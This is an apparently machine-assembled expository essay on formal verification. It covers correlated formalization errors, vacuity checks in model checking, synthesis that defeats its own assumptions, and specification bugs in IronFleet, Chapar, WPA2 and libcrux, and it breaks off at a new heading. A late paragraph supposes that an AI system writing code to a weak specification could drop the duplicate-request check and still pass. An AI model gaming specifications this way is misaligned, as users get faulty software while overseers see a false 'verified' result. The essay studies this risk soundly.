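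In mathematics, an equivalence proof can show that a reviewer was wrong to reject a translation. When Zhang and colleagues re-examined 54 translations that an AI judge had rejected, Lean proved four of them equivalent to versions that people had accepted. In other cases, equivalence could fail because the accepted version had departed from the text, for instance by generalizing the theorem to every commutative ring.

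### What agreement is worth

Suppose each author gets 20% of statements wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time. Suppose also that two wrong versions are equivalent one time in ten. The authors then agree on a wrong version 0.4% of the time, so the share of agreed versions that are wrong is

0.004 / (0.64 + 0.004) ≈ 0.6%.

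Now suppose half of each author's errors come from a misreading that both share. Both authors then make the same mistake 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, each errs independently with probability 1/9, which keeps the overall error rate at 20%. Both are right with probability 0.9 × (8/9)² ≈ 0.711, and independent errors that happen to coincide add about 0.001 to the wrong agreements. The share of agreed versions that are wrong is now

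0.101 / (0.711 + 0.101) ≈ 12%.

| Share of errors that come from a common misreading | Pairs that agree | Agreed versions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 68% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 73% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 81% | 12% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

Even a small overlap between the two authors' mistakes removes much of the benefit of formalizing twice. The authors also agree more often as the overlap grows, so a high rate of agreement may mean that they are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

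The table assumes a perfect equivalence test. If the test misses a third of the equivalent pairs at random, the versions that pass are just as reliable, but with independent errors a person has to read 57% of the pairs instead of 36%. Accepting non-equivalent pairs does more harm. Suppose the test accepts two in five of them, roughly the rate with GPT-5.6 Sol's unrestricted proofs, and the reviewer keeps one version from each accepted pair at random. More than 10% of the kept versions are then wrong, even with fully independent errors.

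### Do separate authors make the same mistakes?

Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same requirements and the system uses the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs.

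The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight failed.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had pioneered N-version programming, and other supporters of the method blamed the way the students had developed the programs and argued that stricter rules would have prevented many of the shared faults. In a 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson said that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never concluded that the method was useless. In their data, voting among three programs still reduced failures by a factor of about 19. At least two of the three failed together on an average of 37 inputs per million, compared with about 1 per million if failures had been independent.

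Authors can fail together without making the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this mathematically in 1985. If p is the chance that an author errs on a given input, the chance that two authors both err is the average of p², which equals the variance of p plus the square of its average. For example, suppose half the texts are hard, and authors misformalize 5% of the easy texts and 35% of the hard ones. Each author then errs 20% of the time, and both err 6.25% of the time, compared with 4% if all texts were equally hard.

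Comparing two versions catches differing mistakes more reliably in theorem statements than in missile-launch decisions. Two programs that wrongly answer "launch" agree even if their faults differ, but different mistakes in formalizing a theorem usually produce versions that are not equivalent, which alerts a person to the problem. The dangerous errors are those where both formalizers misread the text in the same way.

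Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one set of multiple-choice tests, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, though, so the rate of matching errors in Lean statements could be much lower.

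In CLEVER, AI systems seldom repeated the human authors' known errors in formal specifications. The three systems that Sosso and colleagues tested produced a specification equivalent to the reference for only five of the 81 tasks with a faulty reference or helper. Many of those errors were slips in Lean notation, however, which another author is unlikely to repeat. The audit also found faults largely through disagreements between the AI systems and the references, so it could easily have missed misreadings they shared.

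It is probably better to have the two formalizations written by a person and a model, or by models from different developers, than by two runs of one model. When CLEVER's reference specification and an AI system's were both defensible, Claude's specification in its first round of attempts was usually stricter than the reference, while GPT-5.4's was usually looser. Two authors that differ in this way will disagree more often, which takes more reviewing time but exposes more of the choices each has made. Changing the authors doesn't help if the text they are formalizing is wrong, because two faithful translations of a false sentence will agree.

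## Detecting properties that hold vacuously in model checking

In model checking, a sensible property can hold for a trivial reason in one particular system, whereas a Lean theorem with contradictory hypotheses is vacuous wherever anyone uses it. The standard example is the property "a grant eventually follows every request", for a device that shares a resource among several users. This property holds in any system where nobody ever makes a request.

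A model checker represents a system as a set of states with arrows between them, and a run is an endless path along the arrows. Temporal logic describes runs with a few operators:

- G p ("always p") means that p holds at every step.
- F p ("eventually p") means that p holds now or at some later step.
- X p ("next p") means that p holds at the next step.

In linear temporal logic, the example is written G(request → F grant). A model checker outputs a counterexample if some run violates the property. If every run satisfies it, the checker usually reports only "passed", which gives the engineer nothing to inspect.

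Vacuous passes are common. *Regular Vacuity* (Bustan, Flaisher and colleagues, 2005) quotes a 1997 estimate by the verification group at IBM's Haifa research laboratory. In the group's experience, typically 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the model of the environment. The estimate is based on several years of work, not on a published sample.

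### Replacing part of a property

The IBM group also gave the first formal definition of a vacuous pass. A property passes vacuously if some part of it can be replaced with anything and the property still passes.

A tool cannot try every replacement, but Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi showed in 1999 that one is enough when the part occurs only once in the property. The tool replaces the part with "false" if it is under an even number of negations and with "true" if the number is odd. This makes the property as hard to satisfy as possible, so if it still passes, it would pass with any other replacement.

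In the example, "request → F grant" means "no request, or eventually a grant". "Request" is under one negation and "grant" is under none, so there are two replacements to try:

- Replacing "grant" with "false" gives G(request → F false). Since "false" never holds, this means "there is never a request".
- Replacing "request" with "true" gives G F grant, which means "grants recur forever".

The example system has a request signal, a grant signal and three states. Both signals are off in the idle state, the request signal is on in the waiting state, and the grant signal is on in the granted state. The system can stay idle or move to waiting. It moves from waiting to granted, and from granted back to idle. The table compares this system with two altered versions.

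| System | A grant follows every request | There is never a request | Grants recur forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | pass | fail | fail |
| No arrow from idle to waiting | pass | pass | fail |
| System cannot stay idle | pass | fail | pass |

The original property passes in all three systems, but the pass is non-vacuous only in the system as designed. In the version without an arrow to the waiting state, the engineer may have forgotten to connect the request signal. The check identifies "grant" as irrelevant because no request ever comes, so what should follow one makes no difference. In the version that cannot stay idle, grants recur anyway, so "request" is irrelevant. That could be harmless, or it could mean that the model wrongly forces users to make requests repeatedly.

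### Reading the witness

A failed replacement is evidence that the original property does not hold vacuously, and it comes with a counterexample run to inspect. In the system as designed, the counterexample to "there is never a request" is a run that cycles through idle, waiting and granted. That run is a witness for the original property because it contains a request and shows how the system responds.

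The engineer should read the witness even though the property passed non-vacuously. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the witness could show the grant arriving 900 steps after the request, which would suggest that the property is too weak. "Eventually" also includes the present, so a grant at the same step as the request satisfies the property.

The same check exposes the traffic-light controller that keeps all its lights red. The property is G ¬(green₁ ∧ green₂), meaning the two roads never have a green light at the same time. Replacing green₁ with "true" gives "road 2 never has a green light", which is true of this controller. For a working controller, the altered property fails, and the witness is a run in which road 2 gets a green light.

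A witness sometimes needs more than one run. Branching-time logics can also express that a run with a given feature exists, for example that the system can reach a state where a or b holds. *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2004) shows that if one path leads to a and another to b, the witness needs both paths. Gurfinkel and Chechik recommend a vacuity check with every model-checking run.

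### Checking every part of a property

The 1997 method from IBM worked on a restricted class of properties and replaced only one part of each. Kupferman and Vardi extended the check to every part and to a much richer logic, which meant checking many altered versions of each property. Purandare and Somenzi (2002), in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, reduced the computation by checking a property and all its altered versions in a single pass, working from the innermost parts outwards. Strengthening one part changes the set of states that satisfy the surrounding formula in a known direction, so the program can use the result for one version to speed up the next. In most of their experiments, the thorough check took about as long as plain model checking, and occasionally less time.

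They tested 588 properties on 88 models. Of the 470 that passed, 100 (about one in five) passed vacuously. The 1997 method found only 34 vacuous passes, perhaps partly because it could handle only 411 of the 588 properties.

The older method missed problems in the verification of a floating-point multiplier. Many of the multiplier's properties had the form "if p holds now, q holds three steps later". The older method replaced q with "false", which turned the property into "p never holds". That failed at once because p did hold at the start of a computation, so the method reported no problem. Purandare and Somenzi also replaced the individual signals in one property, which said that valid inputs lead to a valid output, and the property still passed after 20 of the 24 replacements. Investigating these passes, they found that the environment model never set one of the multiplier's inputs and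 that an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent. They also learned that the output was valid for all inputs, so they could drop the condition and check a stronger property.

The thorough check also raises some false alarms. In a model of philosophers who share chopsticks with their neighbours, the property described each philosopher as holding the left chopstick, the right one, both or neither. The model stored each chopstick as a separate bit. The check reported vacuous passes because a shorter property about the bits had the same meaning. IBM's remark that vacuous passes always indicate a real problem therefore does not hold for this more thorough check, although Purandare and Somenzi report that most of the vacuous passes led to better verification.

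### Signals that occur more than once

Replacing one occurrence at a time can miss a signal that has no effect. Consider the property that at every step either "busy" is off and "acknowledge" is on, or both are on. This only requires "acknowledge" to be on at every step, so "busy" is irrelevant. But replacing only one occurrence of "busy" gives a property that requires "busy" to be always on or always off, depending on which occurrence is replaced. If the signal varies, both altered properties fail, and the check gives the wrong result that "busy" matters. The tool has to replace both occurrences together.

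Another problem is that "true" and "false" may then no longer be the hardest replacements. For example, G(p → X p) means that once p holds, it continues to hold. Replacing p throughout with either "true" or "false" makes the property trivial. A tool that tried only these two replacements would report a vacuous pass in every system that satisfies the property.

Armoni and colleagues solved this in 2003 by replacing the repeated part with a new signal that can take any value at each step. A signal that is on at one step and off at the next violates the property, so the tool correctly reports that p matters. For properties of single runs, this check is in the same complexity class as ordinary model checking.

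The new signal also makes the verdict more stable. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, point out that under the earlier definition, adding an unrelated signal to the model could change the verdict on this property. Suppose a system has a single state, in which p always holds. Any formula about p then has the same value at every step, so every replacement passes and the property counts as vacuous. If an engineer adds a clock signal that alternates on and off, replacing p with the clock signal makes the property fail, so the property becomes non-vacuous even though p behaves as before.

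Gurfinkel and Chechik found that the 2003 definition has a similar weakness in branching-time logic. They proposed a definition under which models that behave the same way always get the same verdict. Applying it can take exponential time, but for properties that must hold on all runs, detecting a vacuous pass is no harder than model checking.

A list of irrelevant parts can also be ambiguous. Suppose the property is G(p → (q ∨ r)) and the tool reports that q and r are both irrelevant. It may be that p occurs and both q and r hold whenever it does, so the property would still hold if either one were false, but not if both were. Or p may never occur, so the property would hold even if both were false. Only the second case suggests that part of the system is disconnected. Gurfinkel and Chechik's 2004 method distinguishes the two cases by finding the largest sets of parts that are irrelevant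 together. With n signals this can take 3ⁿ model-checking runs (59,049 for ten signals), though they expected a specialized algorithm to do much better in practice.

### Assertions in hardware languages

Engineers often write hardware properties in industrial languages such as SystemVerilog Assertions, which describe sequences of events with regular expressions. Bustan and colleagues extended vacuity checks to these expressions. In one of their examples, a property requires a grant one step after a request is acknowledged. Its trigger is a request, then any number of steps without an acknowledgment, then an acknowledgment. If the property still passes when any other sequence replaces everything after the request in the trigger, the system is ignoring acknowledgments and grants at every step after a request.

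This check takes exponentially more computation because the tool has to consider every possible set of time intervals instead of only sets of individual steps. Bustan and colleagues therefore suggest using weaker definitions of vacuity or restricting how assertions use regular expressions. If all occurrences of an expression are under an even number of negations, or all are under an odd number, ordinary model checking is enough.

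Vacuity checks are particularly useful when a language model writes assertions for an existing design and a developer keeps those that pass. Suppose the model writes 100 assertions, of which 20 have a trigger that never occurs, and half of the other 80 are true of the design. All 20 vacuous assertions pass, along with 40 of the others, so a third of the assertions the developer keeps test nothing. A vacuity check removes these, but it does not remove an assertion that accurately describes a bug in the design, because that assertion passes non-vacuously.

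### Properties written before the system

Some design teams write the properties first and then build a system to satisfy them, so there is no system yet to check them against. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues (2008) adapted vacuity detection to this case in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*. They call a specification inherently vacuous if replacing some part of it with an arbitrary signal gives an equivalent specification. They proved that a specification is inherently vacuous exactly when it passes vacuously in every system that satisfies it. Checking for inherent vacuity is no harder, in the worst case, than checking whether any system can satisfy the specification.

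Beginners' mistakes often produce inherent vacuity. Someone who wants to express "once the error signal is on, it stays on" might write G(error → (error U error)). The formula "p U q" means that q holds now or later, and that p holds at every step before then. If the error signal is on now, "error U error" is already true, so the property holds in every system, even one where the signal later turns off. A correct version is G(error → X error).

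A misplaced negation can have the opposite effect. The requirement in another example is that if no grant comes one step after a request, none may come two steps after it. A novice might write

G ¬(request → X(¬grant → X grant)).

The negation of "if A then B" is "A and not B", so the specification requires a request at every step and forbids all grants after the first step. The check reveals the mistake because the last "grant" is redundant. At every step, the specification already forbids a grant at the next step, so it also forbids one two steps later.

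In larger specifications, redundancy often arises because different people wrote different parts. Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a real hardware block with 50 formulas, where 9 formulas in a set of 17 were redundant. Redundancy is not always a mistake. One engineer may require an event to occur eventually in normal mode, while another requires it in test mode. If the system is always in one of these modes, the two requirements together mean only that the event recurs forever. The team may still keep them separate in case one changes later.

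A looser version of the test looks for a stronger specification that some system could still satisfy. For example, suppose every request must eventually lead to a grant of type 1 or type 2. A system could satisfy this by giving only grants of type 1. The test reveals this, so the designer can decide whether to require both types.

### Changing the system instead

Coverage metrics work the other way round: they leave the properties alone and make small changes to the system. If the altered system still satisfies every property, then no property covers the behaviour that changed. Purandare and Somenzi describe coverage and vacuity as two ways of measuring how snugly the properties fit the model. (Mutation tests for program specifications use the same idea as coverage.)

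Coverage can reveal a missing requirement that a vacuity check misses. In the three-state system as designed, "a grant eventually follows every request" passes non-vacuously. If a coverage check changes the system so that the grant signal is also on in the idle state, the property still passes, so nothing in the specification forbids grants that nobody requested.

The designer may not want to cover every possible change. A specification that fixed the value of every signal at every step would have complete coverage, but it would be almost as detailed as the design, so people would find it hard to judge whether it describes the behavior they want.

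### Synthesis tools that defeat their own assumptions

A synthesis tool builds a system that satisfies a given temporal-logic specification. Like a prover, it may return an unintended solution, such as the traffic-light controller with all its lights red.

A less obvious problem arises from assumptions about the environment, which is everything outside the system. The specification usually has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". A system also satisfies this specification when the assumptions fail, and its own behaviour can make them fail. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player.

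They give a specification with two assumptions and one guarantee:

- Requests recur forever.
- After each request, there is no further request until a grant comes.
- If both assumptions hold, a grant comes one step after every request.

A system that never gives a grant satisfies this specification. After the first request, the environment must either make another request without having received a grant or stop making requests. Either breaks an assumption, so the system no longer has to guarantee anything.

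One remedy is to consider whether the system or the environment breaks a rule first. GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic, is popular for synthesis because it can express many designs and requires much less computation than full temporal logic. Under its usual interpretation, the system must keep its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its step-by-step assumptions. Withholding the first grant breaks a guarantee before the environment has broken any such assumption, so the tool can no longer use that solution.

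This rule stops working if the guarantee is only that a grant comes eventually, because the system can withhold grants forever without having broken the guarantee at any particular moment. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues show that the tool can still defeat the assumptions in this case.

Another remedy is to use only assumptions that the environment can meet whatever the system does. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls such assumptions "ensurable". Designers can test for this by swapping the roles and using a synthesis tool to try to build an environment that always meets the assumptions. The specification above fails this test, because an environment that never receives a grant cannot meet both assumptions. The designer could replace "requests recur forever" with "whenever no request is waiting for a grant, another request eventually comes". An environment can always meet this assumption,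 so the system cannot make it fail by withholding grants. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues consider ensurability a rather strong requirement, however, since reasonable assumptions may depend on some cooperation from the system.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) keeps such assumptions but requires that the system never prevent the environment from meeting them. This requires changing the synthesis algorithm, because designers cannot express the requirement by adding another temporal property to the specification. The temporal properties used in GR(1) specifications apply to each run separately, but whether the system prevented something depends on what else the environment could have done.

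A system can also exploit a broken assumption that it did not cause. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues imagine a flight control system that has to work only if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the system may stop serving planes entirely and still meet its specification. Some synthesis methods therefore reward a system for keeping its guarantees even when an assumption fails, or require that small violations of the assumptions cause only small failures.

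Designers often add assumptions because no system can meet the original specification in every environment. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) presents an algorithm that looks for the weakest possible assumption that restricts only the environment. A weak assumption is less likely to be false in practice. The developers of a robot forklift (*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, 2016) had assumed that the distance sensor would show a clear path as soon as the robot turned. They found nothing wrong when they inspected the synthesized controller, but when they ran it, the forklift turned in a corner, faced another wall and stopped. They considered the weaker assumption that turning would eventually lead to a clear path. This was still too strong, because the forklift could then turn once and wait for the obstacle to disappear. They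 found a realistic assumption too complicated to write in GR(1).

Synthesis tools can also use vacuity checks directly. *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (Bloem, Chockler and colleagues, 2017) combines the usual requirement on all runs with a requirement that certain runs exist. For each way of strengthening the specification by replacing a part, the system must have a witness, which is a run that satisfies the original specification but not the strengthened one. The traffic light system must therefore have a run in which road 1 gets a green light and a run in which road 2 does.

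The requirement rules out the controller with all its lights red, but not one that gives each road a single green light and then stays red forever. The tool described in *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* can therefore keep building systems with additional witnesses until the user decides that the result matches the intent.

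## Specification errors found in verified software

A bug in verified software may come from the specification, from unverified code around the proved part, or from the verification tools. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for all three kinds of bug, spending more than eight months reviewing and testing three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Two of the systems, IronFleet and Verdi, keep copies of a service on several servers so that it keeps running if one fails. The third, Chapar, does this for a simple database. The researchers found 16 bugs.

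| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, although Fonseca and colleagues specifically searched for bugs there. (One sentence of the paper mentions four tool bugs, but the paper lists and describes only three.)

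### A request that could count twice

IronFleet's developers set out to prove linearizability, which means that the group of servers behaves like a single server handling one request at a time. Programmers using such a system generally also expect it to carry out each request exactly once.

Executing each request exactly once is difficult because networks lose messages. Suppose a counter stands at 5 and a client asks the server to add 1. The server does so, but its reply is lost, so the client sends the request again. If the server doesn't recognize the repeat, it adds 1 again, and the user sees 7 instead of 6.

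IronFleet recognizes repeated requests, but its specification doesn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of the server's code, and the altered server still passed verification. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a counter and proved that a single operation could take the counter to any value.

No user of IronFleet would have seen a double count, because the code prevented it even though the specification did not require it to. But if a programmer had accidentally broken this feature, the code would still have passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the omission and added a comment about it to the code, but did not accept that it was a bug. They had known about it, they did not take linearizability to include exactly-once execution, and the application could filter out repeats itself. As with "density" in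 the Erdős problems, the two sides agreed on what had been proved but disagreed about what the term "linearizability" covers.

The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. One client stores a photo and then a post announcing it, and any client that can see the post should also be able to see the photo. Once the post read "Uploaded", the test was supposed to check that the photo was not empty. It instead checked that the post was not empty, which is always true at that point, so the test could never fail.

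### Faults around the proofs

The shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the network, the disk and the available memory. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but didn't stop clients from putting line breaks inside a command. A client could therefore insert extra commands, which made later requests return wrong values. Verdi also erased its old saved copy of the data before it safely wrote the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

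Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its shim layer sent updates over UDP, which can drop or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties they had assumed. That is correct, but users whose networks lack those properties don't get the guarantee.

One of the eleven bugs is harder to classify because it crashed code generated from a verified function. The function lists the log entries that a lagging server has missed, and it calls itself once per entry. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the program ran out of stack memory. The proof is valid but does not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues counted the bug under the shim layer because the runtime system provides the stack.

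The tool bugs were potentially the most misleading, since they could produce a "verified" result with no proof behind it. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started. The build program read the verifier's summary, which reported no errors, and stopped before reaching the message about the crash, so it accepted every program, including one that asserted "false". Interrupting the verifier from the keyboard could also make it report success. None of these failures came from the parts of the tools that reason about proofs. A developer can catch such failures by regularly running the whole toolchain on a false claim and checking that it reports an error.

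### WPA2: a proof that stopped too early

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues proved that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption without violating either property. Their key-reinstallation attack works like this:

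1. The access point sends the third message. The device installs the key, starts numbering its packets and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and restarts its packet numbers.
4. The device encrypts new packets with a key and packet numbers that it has already used.

The encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the packet number. If packets p₁ and p₂ get the same stream k, the attacker sees p₁ ⊕ k and p₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Combining these gives

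(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂,

and k has disappeared. An attacker who can guess the content of one packet can then read the other.

The attacker never learns the key and cannot forge any of the four messages, so both properties still hold. The specification lacked a requirement that a device never use the same packet number twice with the same key. Adding this requirement to the 2005 proof would have required a larger model, because the existing one did not include installing the key. Devices that followed the Wi-Fi standard correctly were vulnerable, so the fault was in the specification and not in anyone's programming.

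The repair is to stop a device from resetting its packet numbers when it receives a key it has already installed. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger also modelled key installation and packet numbering, and proved that WPA2 with such repairs resists the attack.

### libcrux: a wrong formula and unchecked proofs

The specification of the cryptographic library libcrux contained mathematical mistakes. The company Cryspen develops libcrux in Rust and has verified parts of it. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code. One of these nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another has the same effect as the WPA2 attack. A 32-bit message counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and the library then reuses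 numbers that must never repeat under the same key.

The other four are in specification and proof code. Two of them concern the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and compresses some of them to d bits. To decompress a value y, the standard multiplies it by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor and rounding down:

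⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The value 1,664 is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, so the author probably copied it from there.

| d | y | Standard | Cryspen's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, a post by Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, says the two formulas disagree on every input for the values of d that ML-KEM uses. That is slightly overstated. For d = 11, they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, because the extra 640 in the numerator is less than the divisor.

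The error would still break a program that followed the specification. ML-KEM encodes each bit of a secret message by decompressing it with d = 1, adds noise, and later reads anything from 833 to 2,496 as a 1. The correct codes, 0 and 1,665, leave plenty of room for noise. The specification's codes, 832 and 2,496, are so close to the boundaries that noise of +1 flips the bit. A test lemma stating that 0 decompresses to 0 would have exposed the mistake for every d up to 10.

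The other ML-KEM error was in one line of the specification's encryption procedure. To multiply polynomials quickly, ML-KEM converts them into a different representation, and it has to convert the product back before adding it to anything unconverted. The line left out the conversion back, so it added values in incompatible representations.

Symbolic Software found that libcrux's Rust code does both calculations correctly. An attempt to prove that this code met the wrong specifications should therefore have failed and revealed the errors. But according to Symbolic Software, the project's settings made the verifier accept the relevant claims without checking them. The verifier also accepted a false lemma unchecked, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The default settings skipped slow proofs, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned them on, yet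 the project's status page listed the file as fully verified. The false lemma is therefore better classed as a failure in running the tools than as a specification error. The fourth error was a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a signature standard, which undermined proofs that relied on it as an axiom.

Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first reports, which concerned unverified code, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that Cryspen had not yet verified all of libcrux, that its guarantees covered only the verified modules, and that the documentation listed the verified modules and properties. He discussed two of the recent bugs, one in an unverified wrapper and one that he had introduced himself, in code that his test machines never ran. He also wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic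 Software later published the ML-KEM errors in answer to that sentence, so his reply does not address them.

Whether the sentence was wrong depends on what "verified code" means. Symbolic Software counts the faulty modules as verified because the status page listed them that way. But if nobody had run the modules' proofs, they were not verified, and the mistake was in the status page. Bhargavan wrote that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen accepts a change, while Symbolic Software says that the default settings skip part of the checking. Both could be true if the automatic check used the default settings.

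They also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, rejected its fixes and later adopted them, while Bhargavan asked reviewers to work with Cryspen constructively and be patient. Neither side is neutral, since Kobeissi's company sells audits and Bhargavan wrote the ML-KEM specification. But anyone can confirm that the constant is wrong by redoing the arithmetic, without trusting either side.

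Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

### What one of the 123-library proofs covers

In a joint project of Anthropic and the company Theorem, Claude produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries using specifications that leave less room for mistakes of this kind. The specifications come from existing fuzz tests, small programs that pass arbitrary data to a library so that a testing tool can search for crashes. The theorem for one fuzz test rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions on any input under 64 MB.

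As EconoTimes reports, it applies to a single-threaded program compiled into one self-contained file for RISC-V processors, running in a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. It therefore leaves out:

- parts of the library that the test program never uses;
- programs that run several threads at once;
- the different machine code that runs on Intel or Arm processors;
- wrong answers that no assertion checks for;
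- older copies of the library, if Claude had to fix a bug before the proof went through.

What the theorem guarantees depends on the test. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original, the theorem guarantees that the round trip works, but it guarantees only the absence of crashes if the test just calls the library and discards the answer.

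Reusing tests helps because people wrote them earlier and for another purpose, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit the proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had complained about such adjustments in verification. "Does not crash" also means much the same thing for every library, so reviewers can concentrate on the shared model of the processor and Linux. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

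OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of library bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat. The proofs took a few weeks and run to about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. Anthropic is publishing some of them, along with the specifications that Claude could not prove, and has invited others to check the work.

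Stronger specifications require more reading. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. To state that claim formally, someone must translate the standard into formal language, and Cryspen's ML-KEM specification went wrong at that step.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) presents Google DeepMind's proofs of security properties for the machine code of Signal's protocol library. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules. The system accepts a proof only after Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, which should prevent unchecked proofs like those in libcrux. But a reviewer could easily overlook a wrong constant in the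 26,000 trusted lines.

### What verification removed

Few bugs have been found in the parts with completed proofs. For comparison with the three verified systems, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified ones. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each of the four systems. The unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, so the totals are not comparable, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive. Fonseca and colleagues also cite an earlier test of 11 compilers that found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in the verified compiler CompCert.

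Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University jointly developed the cryptographic library HACL\*. Bhargavan reports that it consists of about 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code, even though it makes up just over 1% of the library.

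A recent attack on a version of zlib verified in Lean gave a similar result. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The test ran the program 105 million times and, in the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), found no memory errors in the application's own code. The proofs covered neither the overflow nor a second bug, which allowed a denial-of-service attack.

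These counts probably understate specification errors, because running a program reveals such an error only if the program also misbehaves. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component fails only when the code has a bug and a gap in the specification or the tools lets that bug through. IronFleet's server and libcrux's ML-KEM code worked because their programmers knew what the code should do without relying on the specification. Testing specifications directly finds more errors, and IronSpec, a later set of tools, found ten in verified projects.

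The second safeguard is weaker when an AI system writes code to fit a given specification. A system looking for the fastest server that passes IronFleet's checks could leave out the code that recognizes repeated requests, and users would see the counter reach 7.

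## Testing whether a program specification is strong enough

A specification should accept all correct behaviour (soundness) and reject all incorrect behaviour (completeness). A proof that a program meets its specification shows that the specification accepts that program's behaviour, but not what else it accepts. For example, IronFleet's specification accepted its correct server, but it would also have accepted a server that carries out the same request twice.

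"Correct" means what the user intended, but no tool can look that up, so many tools compare the specification with the program instead. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines P as the set of input-output pairs that the program can produce and S as the set that the specification accepts. It calls the specification sound if P ⊆ S and complete if S ⊆ P. Verification proves only soundness. Comparing against the program works if the program is right, but if it has a bug, a specification that is complete in this sense describes the bug too.

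### The largest element of an array

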